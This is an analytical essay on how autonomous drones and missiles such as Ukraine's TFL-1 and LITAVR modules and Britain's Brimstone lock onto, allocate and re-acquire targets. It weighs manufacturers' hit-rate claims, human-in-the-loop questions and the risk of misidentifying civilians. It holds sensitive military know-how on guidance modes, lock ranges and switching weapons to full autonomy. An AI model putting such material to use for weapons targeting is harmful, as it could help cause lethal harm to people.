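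It's less clear whether a person or the software initially finds the target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* quotes Ukraine's defence ministry as writing that the LITAVR's guidance system "identifies the target" and flies the drone until it hits. If the software highlights the target, it selects a candidate and a person confirms it. With a single Shahed in an empty sky, the result is the same as if a person had found the target. The results could differ if a friendly drone were nearby and the software highlighted that one.

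### Prices, ranges and hit rates

Nearly all the published figures come from the manufacturers.

| | TFL-1 | Last Mile | LITAVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock range | Not published | 500 m for stationary targets, 150 m for moving ones | Up to 2 km, depending on the weather |
| Price | $50–100 for the module, 18,500 hryvnias for a Vyriy-10 drone fitted with it | Unclear in June 2025 | 83,000 hryvnias for the whole interceptor |
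| Claimed gain in hits | Two to four times as many | None reported | None reported |
| Reported by | CSIS, Defence Matters | Kyiv Post | Defender Media, through Censor.NET |

At these ranges, the software usually steers for less than a minute after a person has chosen the target. At 120 km/h, the highest speed at which TAF says its module can fix a target, a drone covers 500 metres in 15 seconds. A LITAVR at its top speed of 300 km/h covers 2 km in 24 seconds, though chasing a moving target takes longer.

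F-Drones has fitted terminal guidance as standard on new LITAVR interceptor drones since March 2026 and is upgrading older ones. The company says it accepted a lower profit instead of raising the price.

The Fourth Law and Vyriy, which makes the drone, claim that the TFL-1 produces two to four times as many hits at about 10 per cent higher cost. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data and that the companies give no figures for false locks. The false-lock rate would be the most useful figure for assessing the choice of target, because it measures how often a drone heads for something the pilot didn't mark.

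In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Azhnyuk says that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with his products, but he calls the results preliminary. CSIS says that autonomous navigation in general raises the rate from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and describes this as three to four times more successful. That is correct for a starting rate of 20 per cent, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold. The same report puts the rate for highly skilled pilots who steer by hand at 30 to 50 per cent, so reaching 70 to 80 per cent would give them only 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hits. A unit that gave its new modules to its best pilots could therefore report a large improvement that came partly from the pilots' skill.

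The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 of them crash or lose contact before the pilot has marked a target, and 48 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is 80 per cent if only flights that locked onto a target are counted, and 48 per cent if all launches are. Neither Azhnyuk's figure nor the one from CSIS comes with an explanation of which flights it covers.

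Units also have a reason to report hits. According to Defence Matters, confirmed strikes with TFL-1 drones can earn extra points that units exchange for equipment under an official scheme, and the authorities haven't published the detailed criteria for confirming a hit. The claims could still be true. A tracker plausibly helps when a pilot would otherwise fly the last few hundred metres blind, but the size of the gain is unknown.

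### How far the modules have spread

In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, according to CSIS. That equals about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used such drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". The technology worked reasonably well on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. On the small drones used at the front, it had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

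Less than two weeks later, TAF advertised a lock at the same distance. Both statements may be true, because a tracker can follow a dark blur against a lighter field without recognising it as a tank. But if the pilot can't identify the blur either, the pilot is marking a shape and guessing that it is a military vehicle. A longer lock range helps a rule that depends on human choice only if the pilot's picture is clear enough at that range to identify the target.

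The Institute for the Study of War also describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition. The drone appeared to lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Critics of the early Maverick described the same kind of failure.

Both think-tank assessments are more than a year old, and later reports describe wider use. The Kyiv Independent calls last-mile targeting fairly standard on FPV drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that many drones use a target lock, according to UNIAN. The lock is useful on the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, even without jamming, because steep dives can interrupt the satellite link.

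That month the defence ministry said its units used more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that it wanted such functions on every drone at the front, according to Фокус's *Тотальная война дронов*. These are types of system, and they include more than target locks, so we can't tell from the figure how many drones have a target lock.

Fibre-optic drones are another answer to jamming, and they need no tracker. They trail a cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, much as one version of the Spike missile does. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable has drawbacks, including that it can lead the enemy back to the operator, but it lets a person watch and steer until impact. An army facing jamming therefore has an option besides letting software finish the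 attack or losing the drone.

### When the software recognises the target

CSIS describes terminal guidance as beginning once a target has been identified, "whether via ATR or manual operator input". Either automatic target recognition (ATR) or a pilot can provide the initial target, and the final approach is the same. Several Ukrainian systems have ATR software.

ZIR is a module with a camera and a trained recognition model. According to CSIS, it automatically detects targets, locks onto them from 1 km away and can operate by itself up to 3 km away. Its maker trained it to recognise infantry, tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, as well as civilian cars, minivans and lorries. The maker may have included civilian cars so that the drone can avoid them, so the list doesn't show that the company treats them as targets. Since the model recognises both military and civilian classes, something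 else has to determine which ones the drone may attack. CSIS doesn't mention confirmation by a pilot when describing ZIR, although it writes elsewhere that people still make engagement decisions in Ukraine.

The pilot may also see the software's choice before seeing the target. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, summarised a report on the army's use of AI with the remark that you may not see the target at all, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it (Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*). A pilot who confirms such a square without being able to make out the object relies on the software to identify it.

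Ukraine's medium-range drones go further, at least on paper. In June 2026, the defence ministry described how AI works in "middle strike" systems, which attack supply routes and depots up to 200 km behind the front. As Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays it, the steps are:

1. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map.
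2. The onboard computer takes over navigation and targeting there.
3. The software analyses the video and looks for military equipment that matches patterns it learned in training.
4. When it recognises a valid target, it automatically assigns a tracking marker.
5. It steers the drone into the final dive.

The fourth step matters most here because, in this account, the software places the tracking marker, which is the seed. Euromaidan Press doesn't say whether an operator approves the marker before the dive. If an operator with a working link has to press a button between steps 4 and 5, the drone resembles the LITAVR. If not, the machine selects the vehicle, within a map square and from types of equipment that people have chosen.

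The ministry also claims that the software can tell real equipment from decoys by its shape, surface and heat. Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse it. This is some evidence that they take the software's ability to recognize vehicles seriously, though they may paint the stripes because it is easy and worth doing even against a system that seldom works.

Official wording on the subject is often ambiguous. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in April 2026 that a drone can strike by itself after a target has been detected, according to 24 Канал's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте*. In that report, he didn't say whether a pilot or the software detects the target.

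### Whether a person still chooses

Most people with direct knowledge say that a person makes the targeting decision. Zhluktenko said that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. In October 2026, an association of Ukrainian arms makers told РБК-Украина, in *Год до войны без людей?*, that most combat systems leave the final decision to open fire to a commander or operator. Both statements allow for exceptions, but neither source lists any.

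Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian missile and drone maker Fire Point, believes a person should make the final decision. But she told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that her company uses two approaches. In the first, a person takes part directly in the critical decision. In the second, the system carries out some stages by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. The second approach gives the operator little control if the link fails, and these systems are needed mainly because links fail.

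Another expert told UNN that the operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for and identifies the target on its own. That matches the ministry's description from June. Another speaker in the article said AI cannot yet decide which vehicle to follow. He said it can only identify the object that most closely matches a stored picture and head towards it.

The last two statements seem to conflict, perhaps because the speakers mean different things by "decision". A program that compares pictures doesn't weigh reasons for attacking one lorry and sparing another, as an officer would. But if three lorries are in view and the drone flies to the one that scores highest, the program's calculation, however simple, has determined which lorry is attacked, and that is target selection in the sense that matters to the people inside.

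In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer who works with the National Guard said current systems have "task-level autonomy", with automatic tracking and terminal guidance but no reliable system that does everything. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said automatic decision-making was still missing, but another developer said both sides already had the capability and didn't use it widely. The interviews suggest that complete systems exist in trials or small numbers, but don't support the claim that machines routinely choose targets in Ukraine.

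The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because these drones spend so long over Russian cities. That view fits less well with the ministry's later account of middle-strike drones. The two accounts may concern different weapons, since deep-strike drones fly much further than 200 km and often attack fixed sites such as refineries. But roads and depots 200 km behind the front also have civilian traffic.

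Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the newspaper that software trained mostly on footage from cheap analogue cameras can distinguish a tank from a person but can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A pilot who marks the target at least has a chance to make those distinctions, but when the software marks it, they depend on the choice of area and on limiting the target list to objects such as tanks, which civilians don't drive. That protection weakens as the list grows and includes more ordinary lorries.

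In a Russian case from August 2026, investigators recovered a computer and readable object-recognition software from the wreck of a drone, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Such software can show what the drone was able to recognise, but by itself it wouldn't prove that no operator had marked the target, because recognition software also draws the boxes that pilots choose targets from.

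### One computer for both

*Mission-Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* describes a target lock that the American sensor maker Teledyne FLIR sells for small attack drones. According to the company, modules priced at $100 or less usually rely on basic contrast tracking, and clutter or sharp turns by the target easily disrupt it. FLIR's lock runs on the same powerful computer as the company's full autonomy package, together with a complete set of automatic target recognition software that is meant to find the target again after something has hidden it.

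FLIR says a customer can go from a person in the loop to fully autonomous missions through "software configuration", without new hardware. The company presents this as a selling point, because a buyer can start with assisted attacks and add autonomy later. It also makes a rule harder to enforce, because two drones could have identical computers, cameras and recognition software while only one waits for a pilot to choose the target.

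This is stronger evidence than the general-purpose chip in Skydio's R1, because FLIR claims that the recognition software already runs on board as part of the lock. The system would lack only permission to start an attack without a person and any mission software needed to do so.

This is a claim on a product page, though, and FLIR doesn't explain what the configuration consists of. It could be a menu option, a paid licence or a software delivery that takes engineers months to test. The company has an interest in making the step sound easy, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones. The page is evidence that one maker designs for both uses and advertises it. It doesn't show that the cheap modules in Ukraine have the same capacity, and FLIR maintains that they are much simpler.

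### A focus aid or the last step

The Kyiv Independent compares last-mile targeting to focus tracking in a digital camera, where the photographer picks out a runner and the camera keeps the runner sharp. On this reading, the module steadies the pilot's aim, and the strike still follows from the pilot's choice. Published accounts of the VGI-9 and TFL-1 support this reading, since they describe modules that have nothing to follow until a pilot locks on to a target. A rule that allowed a person to fly a drone into a lorry by hand, but forbade the same person to mark the lorry and let a tracker finish, might even cause more harm, because a pilot who loses the video feed may hit whatever is beside the road.

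Many cameras also find faces by themselves and pick one to focus on, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Consumer drones changed in a similar way. At first users drew a box around the subject, and later the drone proposed subjects itself.

The manufacturers' plans support the same conclusion. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its road map has five steps: terminal guidance, automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Only the third would move the choice of target from the pilot to the drone. Once the first three are in place, the company hopes, a pilot would only launch the drone and assign a point on the map. CSIS reported that automatic targeting was already in testing. Defender Media writes that interceptor manufacturers often regard terminal guidance as an intermediate stage.

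If a detector is already in place, the remaining step may take as little code as the line that sets the seed in the beach app. Reliable performance is much further off. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. Azhnyuk considers full autonomy feasible in single demonstrations but sees mass deployment as a different challenge.

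Poor reliability isn't much of a safeguard, however. An army short of pilots might accept a detector that misses half the tanks in a field, because those misses waste only some cheap drones. It might do so long before anybody had measured how often the detector mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army lorry, an error that can kill the farmer.

The two readings differ most when the link fails before the pilot has marked a target. A focus aid then has nothing to track, so the drone can only hold its course, turn back or crash, while a system that selects targets can keep searching. Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is closer to the second case. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People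 had chosen the bases and planned the routes, but the public account doesn't establish whether they had also assigned each drone a particular aircraft or whether the software chose one after the signal was lost.

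## A person picks the group, the weapons divide it: Brimstone and drone swarms

In an attack like Spiderweb, planners could assign an aircraft to each drone or let the software find one. They could also pick a group of aircraft and have software assign them among the drones and set the order of the strikes. The best-documented weapon that divides targets this way is Brimstone, a 50 kg British anti-tank missile made by MBDA. Brimstone developed in the opposite direction from follow-me drones. Its first version searched for its own targets, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) later paid for a version that let a person mark them.

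### A search area and a library

Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, traces Brimstone to an early 1980s requirement for a successor to the RAF's cluster bombs. Planners expected to face far more Warsaw Pact tanks than NATO could match, and to have too little time to train replacements if many aircrew were lost. They wanted each jet to be able to destroy several tanks in one pass and then turn away from the guns. When Britain reissued the requirement in 1992, it asked for a completely autonomous weapon. Brimstone entered service in March 2005.

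Brimstone's seeker is a 94 GHz radar, a frequency high enough to give a detailed picture of a vehicle. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, lists the settings for an attack: a target position, the distances at which the search starts and stops, a self-destruct distance and an attack mode. The missile doesn't search until it reaches the start point, so it can pass over friendly troops. It then compares each radar return with a library of target types and accepts or rejects the return.

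CSIS's profile of the missile distinguishes a direct mode, in which the pilot designates a target with the aircraft's own equipment before release, from an indirect mode for targets out of sight, in which the missile searches for vehicles inside a "kill box". But apart from the attack mode, the settings in Mulholland's list describe only places and distances. If two tanks stood near the target position, none of these settings would identify which one the pilot meant.

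Mulholland describes three attack modes. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In a column attack, each missile engages a particular vehicle in the sequence (the "nth target"), depending on how many missiles the crew fires and in what order. In an area attack, each missile uses the target position and its place in the release order to work out a different search area.

The missiles apparently do this without communicating. Mulholland lists a data link among future improvements, so in 2006 the missiles must have divided the group using rules fixed before launch. A crew could know those rules in advance but not the result, which depended on which vehicles were there.

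Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the RAF's 2005 evaluation trials. Think Defence gives 30 hits from 31 missiles for trials in October 2005 alone, so the two counts must cover different sets of firings. Neither account reports how often a missile hit a vehicle other than the one its rule should have assigned it, or how the missiles responded to civilian vehicles.

### Why the RAF added a laser

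Brimstone was designed for massed armour on an open battlefield, but the RAF was soon fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan instead. In June 2008 the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed that the missile would get a second seeker to "provide more capability against the targets we’re up against at the moment", and the Ministry of Defence said the work would make existing weapons more suitable for their environment (FlightGlobal, 2008). According to the same article, another reason for the change was that a "man-in-the-loop" function would reduce the risk of targeting errors and harm to bystanders.

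Al Defaiya's *MBDA's Dual Mode Brimstone Wins Queen's Award* (2014), apparently an announcement from the manufacturer, says the new seeker allows "adherence with strict Rules of Engagement", the orders that tell forces when they may attack. A later FlightGlobal report calls the original radar seeker incompatible with the rules for the conflicts of the time. The most concrete explanation is in Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, which says a school bus full of children looks much the same to such a radar as a pickup full of insurgents. The official statements are vaguer than the trade press but don't conflict with it.

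The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, has a semi-active laser seeker beside the radar. A person marks one object with a laser, and can keep marking it while the missile steers towards the reflected light. The two seekers can also work in turn. In a 2013 test of the next version, Brimstone 2, the missile acquired a vehicle moving at 70 mph by laser and then switched to radar for the last stretch, according to CSIS. The laser spot designated the target, as the owner's tap does in the beach app, and the radar tracked it. The same radar can also find a target without a laser spot.

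It is harder to establish how much of the change was software. Think Defence calls it "a component and software upgrade", and CSIS mentions a laser seeker and improved software. According to the announcement carried by Al Defaiya, 80 per cent of the original seeker design stayed the same, but it gives no separate figure for code. The costs are more informative. A minister told Parliament in 2010 that developing the original missile had cost £370 million and the dual-mode version about £10 million. Each conversion took six to nine months and cost £35,000 to £45,000. CSIS puts the number of converted missiles at 300.

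Letting a person mark the target by laser took a new sensor and months of work on every missile. Switching back takes much less work because the converted missile kept its original radar mode, which the crew can select in the cockpit. Think Defence writes that every version of Brimstone has added capabilities without removing any. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still lists three modes: laser alone, laser with radar, and "Fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement".

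The current model continues this approach. Janes describes Brimstone 3A as a new hardware standard, and Brimstone 3B is a software upgrade to it. The plan was for jets, helicopters and remotely piloted aircraft to share a single stock of identical missiles, with crews selecting the mode in the cockpit. On 19 October 2026 the ministry said clearances were in place for Brimstone 3 on the Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft that can reportedly carry 18 of the missiles. Whether a person picks each target depends on the mode selected and the orders in force.

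### The salvo at Sebha

The RAF returned to the radar mode on 15 September 2011, when two Tornado jets attacked a concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha, in the Libyan desert. This was the mode's first use in combat, six and a half years after the missile entered service. The jets fired 22 missiles, 12 of them in one salvo from one aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* explains that crews in Libya and Afghanistan had until then fired Brimstone one at a time, using laser guidance. In a salvo, the ministry wrote, the radar can guide each missile to a separate target.

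CSIS records seven or eight vehicles destroyed and no reported harm to bystanders. Twenty-two missiles for seven or eight vehicles doesn't look like one missile for each target, and the published accounts don't show why. Some missiles may have missed or hit the same vehicle, others may have found no acceptable target and destroyed themselves, and the ministry may have counted only the wrecks it could confirm.

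People chose this group of vehicles in the sense that they had found it before the attack. To the crew, the targets were the vehicles parked near Sebha that morning. As far as Mulholland's briefing shows, the missiles had no list of those vehicles, only search areas and a library, so another tank that drove into a search area would also have been a valid target. A crew can therefore have a closed group in mind while the weapon works with an open one. At Sebha the two groups probably contained much the same vehicles, since the target was a concentration of armour.

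MBDA later tested the same idea at sea. In what the company called the first "single button" salvo against several small fast boats, three missiles destroyed three boats inside a kill box without damaging neutral vessels nearby. CSIS dates a firing that matches this description to May 2013. It is unclear from MBDA's account whether the neutral vessels were protected by being outside the box or were inside it and spared because the missiles could recognise types of boat, which would be a much more demanding test.

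### Drones that share out targets

Drones can attack in large numbers without dividing the targets among themselves. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small attack drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely, according to an early 2025 CSIS report, so people also divided the targets. CSIS also reported that swarming, in which drones communicate and adapt together, was still at the stage of small-scale experiments in Ukraine.

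Operation Spiderweb, a few months later, is a closer example of a person choosing a group. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone had onboard software that let it adjust its path after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact.

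The article includes the operator's choice of a group, which the Ukrainian account relayed by UNIAN left out. But it is one author's description of what the drones were equipped to do, and it doesn't establish how many lost their signal and then used the function. "Prioritise" could mean that a drone would rank the aircraft in the operator's group and attack the first, or that it would rank everything its camera recognised. The article also doesn't describe any communication between drones. If each ranked the same row of bombers by the same rule, several could pick the same one.

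The American company Anduril divides the work differently in its Altius drones. Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single operator, and Just Security reports that the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. By that account, the software may propose how to divide the targets among the drones, but a person approves each attack. Just Security stresses that this restraint comes from design and procedure, since the drone could carry out the whole mission alone.

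### A seventh vehicle

American policy lets an operator choose "specific target groups", and the United Nations text refers to a "specific group of targets". Neither phrase by itself makes clear whether something that arrives later belongs to the group. For example, an operator might see six vehicles on a screen and commit four weapons, each of which will hit one vehicle. While the weapons are on their way, a seventh vehicle drives up.

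| What the operator committed the weapons to | Can a weapon hit the seventh? | Who settled that |
|---|---|---|
| A closed group: six listed tracks | No, unless the software mistakes it for one of the six | The operator, by listing the six |
| A boundary: any vehicle inside a line on the map | Yes, once it has crossed the line | The operator drew the line and the driver crossed it; the software then takes the vehicle or passes it over |
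| A type: any vehicle that fits a description | Yes, if it fits and is within the weapons' reach | Whoever wrote the description and set the cut-off; the software then applies them |

With the closed group, four weapons can hit any of 15 combinations of the six vehicles, and the operator has accepted all of them. With the boundary, the late arrival brings the number of vehicles inside the line to seven. The operator has then left open 35 combinations, 20 of which include a vehicle the operator never looked at. If the software chose at random, that vehicle would have a four in seven chance of being hit, the same as each vehicle the operator saw. Real weapons use other rules, so the actual chance could differ.

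If a weapon is limited only by a search area, it could attack a bus that takes a wrong turning into that area. Limiting it only by target type might spare the bus, but would allow an attack on a farmer's lorry that matches the type, on a road the operator might never have seen. Brimstone's radar mode applies both limits. A seventh vehicle has to be inside the search area and match the target library, so the missile could hit a tank but should reject a bus. How reliably it rejects the bus depends on the radar picture, which is why the comparison between the school bus and the pickup matters.

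The library can also change. Think Defence reports that boats were added to it not long after the missile entered service, so a Brimstone might attack a type of target that it would have ignored a year earlier. The person who fires the missile may have had no part in the decision to change the library.

A vehicle that joins a column can change which of the others are hit, even if the operator does nothing. Suppose the weapons hit the first four vehicles in a column of six, counted from the front. If a seventh joins at the front, it is hit, and the vehicle that was fourth becomes fifth and survives. If the seventh joins at the back, the same four are hit as before. The driver's choice of where to join therefore determines which vehicles are attacked.

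Only the closed group excludes the seventh vehicle by design, and only while the software keeps the six tracks separate. If the software loses one of the six vehicles behind a barn, it may pick up the seventh instead. A closed group can also become an open one. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The drones could then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

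The article suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. The objection seems right, because a drone that can't tell that formation's tanks from any others is searching for a type of target, even if the commander named a specific group.

### Does dividing a group count as selecting?

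Supporters of allocation can argue that in a closed group the person still chooses the targets. The operator has looked at all six vehicles, judged each to be a legitimate target and accepted an attack on any of them. If the tracking works, the weapons cannot hit a vehicle outside the group. A commander who orders four gun crews to fire on six tanks also leaves them to decide which crew fires at which tank, and most people would still say the commander chose the targets. Software that divides the six vehicles among the weapons may also avoid some harm, because a second strike on a vehicle that is already destroyed adds fragments and fire for no military gain.

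The comparison with gun crews is weak in one respect, because a gunner who sees a tank's crew climb out with their hands up can hold fire. Critics of allocation can reply that once the weapons have the list, nobody judges each object at the moment of attack. An ambulance may stop beside the second vehicle, or the fifth may drive into a village. An operator who fires a salvo of four looks only once, while one who fires a single weapon at a time looks again before each shot and can stop after the first two if the rest surrender.

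Part of this reply also applies to a single target. A Javelin gunner can't call back the missile either, and few people would say that the missile chose the tank. With a group, the operator also has to approve attacking every vehicle on the list, in any order and at any moment the software might pick. If the fifth vehicle is a proper target only until it reaches the village, software that leaves it until last has made a decision the operator would have wanted to make. The operator can prevent this by leaving the fifth vehicle off the list, but only after noticing the village.

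The argument for allocation tends to overlook the number of weapons, which also matters. If the operator commits six weapons to six listed vehicles, all six will be attacked, and the software decides only which weapon attacks which vehicle and in what order. If the operator commits four, the software also decides which two vehicles escape. It then does part of the selecting, though within limits that a person set after looking at every candidate. This is much less troubling than a machine picking from an open group, but it is still a choice between one crew and another that the operator didn't make.

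An operator with four weapons could remove that choice by listing only four vehicles, so that the software would determine only which weapon attacks which vehicle and in what order. But the choice may return if the enemy shoots down one of the weapons on the way, leaving three for four vehicles. Weapons that can reassign targets in flight would then have to select which vehicle to leave out, unless someone had fixed each pairing in advance and accepted that the lost weapon's target would survive.

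## How long and how far one designation stays valid

A designation ages between when a person makes it and when the weapon strikes. Suppose an operator marks a green lorry driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) through open country. The drone's radio link then fails, and smoke hides the lorry from its camera. The smoke lasts 10 seconds in one case and 2 minutes in another. When it clears, the link is still down, but the software finds a green lorry and could attack it.

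The operator's choice expires if the software may now be following a different lorry. A perfect tracker would prevent that, but the choice can also expire while the software is following the same lorry, because the facts behind the operator's judgement have changed. For instance, people may have gathered around the lorry, or the soldiers inside may have surrendered.

Once the software loses sight of the lorry, it is uncertain whether a vehicle it picks up later is the same one. The operator's judgement is only as recent as the last moment when a person could both see the lorry and call off the attack. If only the link to the operator fails, the tracker may stay on the right lorry throughout, but the judgement becomes more out of date. If the link holds and the view is lost, the operator can see that the target has gone and can mark it again when it reappears. With a fire-and-forget missile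 such as Javelin, the judgement dates from launch, even if the missile stays locked on the target.

### Counting the lookalikes

A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and stays out of sight for time *t* may be anywhere within a radius of *vt* from the place where it disappeared. Multiplying the area of that circle by the number of similar vehicles per square kilometre gives the number of lookalikes to expect inside it:

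*expected lookalikes = density × π(vt)²*

Suppose there are 20 similar vehicles per square kilometre. After 10 seconds, the radius is 150 metres and the expected number of similar vehicles inside the circle is about 1.4. After 2 minutes, the radius is 1.8 km and the expected number is about 204. The gap is 12 times as long but the number is 144 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the time. Even after the shorter gap, the chance that the circle contains at least one other similar vehicle is about 76 per cent if those vehicles are scattered at random.

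The formula assumes that the software has the exact position where it lost the lorry, and that the lorry can travel in any direction at up to 15 metres per second. It also assumes that the similar vehicles are evenly spread and look the same as the marked one. If the lorry could reach 20 metres per second, the figure for 2 minutes would rise from 204 to about 362, but other changes would lower it.

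Suppose the same vehicles all keep to roads, and each square kilometre has 4 km of road, so that there are five similar vehicles per kilometre of road. On a single road without junctions, the lorry must be within 150 metres in either direction after 10 seconds, and within 1.8 km after 2 minutes. The expected number of lookalikes within that range is 1.5 after 10 seconds and 18 after 2 minutes. Keeping to the road therefore greatly reduces the number after the longer gap, though it makes almost no difference after the shorter one. Most of that advantage disappears in a town with a dense grid of streets, where the lorry can reach a diamond-shaped area of 2(*vt*)², which would contain about 130 lookalikes after 2 minutes.

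A camera that covers a square 300 metres wide can just take in the whole circle after 10 seconds, and less than 1 per cent of it after 2 minutes. By then it would still show 1.8 similar lorries on average, but if the software has no information about which way the marked lorry went, the chance that the marked lorry is in view is less than one in a hundred. A narrow view reduces the number of candidates without making a match more trustworthy, because it usually leaves out the right lorry too.

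If software that matches by appearance examines every lookalike and wrongly accepts one in 20, the expected number of false matches is 0.07 after a 10-second gap and about 10 after a 2-minute gap. To reduce the number to 0.1 after the 2-minute gap, the software could wrongly accept no more than about one lookalike in 2,000.

### What tests of tracking and re-identification show

Researchers test appearance matching in a task called re-identification. The software compares a picture of one vehicle with a large collection of pictures and ranks the collection by similarity to it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top-ranked picture shows the same vehicle.

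Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions*, compared three recent methods on two collections of drone pictures, VRU and UAV-VeID. In clear weather, the best method's accuracy on the VRU tests fell as the number of candidate vehicles grew, from 98.4 per cent with 1,200 vehicles to 97.0 per cent with 2,400 and 93.3 per cent with 8,000.

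Bad weather reduced accuracy more. On the largest VRU test, the best method's accuracy fell to 89.2 per cent in simulated fog and 83.7 per cent in simulated rain. On UAV-VeID, it fell from 89.4 per cent in clear pictures to 84.1 in fog and 70.9 in rain, so in rain the software ranked the wrong vehicle first in nearly three searches in ten. Tran and Nguyen had trained the software separately for each kind of weather, so a drone that flew into an unexpected shower would probably do worse.

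An error rate of 1.6 per cent among 1,200 vehicles may understate the difficulty of finding one lorry among 204 lookalikes, because ordinary traffic includes many colours and models, whereas an army's lorries may share a model and a coat of paint. Rank-1 tests also assume that the right vehicle is somewhere in the collection, so they don't test whether the software can detect that it is missing. After 2 minutes without a view, the right lorry may well be missing from the picture.

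In *VisDrone-ReID*, Bilbis, Baisa and Jayavel (2026) built a larger test from 80 drone videos, with 9,516 people and vehicles. Their best model put the right object first in 92.22 per cent of searches. But each object appears in only one video, and the collection keeps every tenth frame, so the matching picture may come from a fraction of a second earlier. Even a model trained only on ground-level pictures of pedestrians reached 75.41 per cent.

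A stricter metric, mean average precision, measures how well software ranks all pictures of the right object above pictures of other objects. The best model scored 71.30 per cent overall and 78.11 per cent for cars on this metric. This metric is probably a better guide to how software performs after a long gap, because the software also has to match views from different moments. But it doesn't test whether software can find a car again on a second flight.

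Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, tested continuous tracking instead. They filmed 42 videos with a DJI Mini 4 Pro drone that turned, climbed and zoomed abruptly. The videos average 1,828 frames, or about a minute at 30 frames a second. Vehicles and people leave the picture when the drone turns, and often look larger, smaller or quite different when they return.

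The best of 11 trackers scored 74.81 out of 100 on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker keeps each object's identity. Across seven test videos, it changed an object's identity 256 times, compared with 6,452 times for the worst tracker. Adding appearance matching to one movement-based tracker cut its identity changes from 1,660 to 567. IDF1 also falls when a tracker misses an object, so a score of 74.81 doesn't mean the best tracker followed the wrong object a quarter of the time.

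When something hides a target, trackers usually predict where it is going. Mohammed, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unseen*, explain that this works only briefly because no new observation can correct the prediction. It drifts, and eventually the predicted box no longer overlaps with the target when it reappears. Their own tracker, which adds appearance matching, scored 0.729 on IDF1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with footage they had made to simulate long disappearances on a battlefield.

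These scores combine results from gaps of different lengths. They are good evidence that long gaps cause errors, but they don't show how likely a tracker is to resume on the right lorry after 10 seconds or 2 minutes. To put a figure in a rule, drafters would need tests that hide vehicles for set times, include several of the same model, and sometimes remove the right vehicle.

### When the target is the same but the facts have changed

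The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives several examples of lawful targets that can lose that status. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders can become a protected person "within seconds". A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries military personnel but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A tracker could follow that bus without error and still lead the weapon to an unlawful target.

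A tank is a more stable target because it is a military objective by nature, regardless of how it is being used. But if a family stops beside it, the expected harm to civilians may become excessive, even though the tank itself is still a lawful target.

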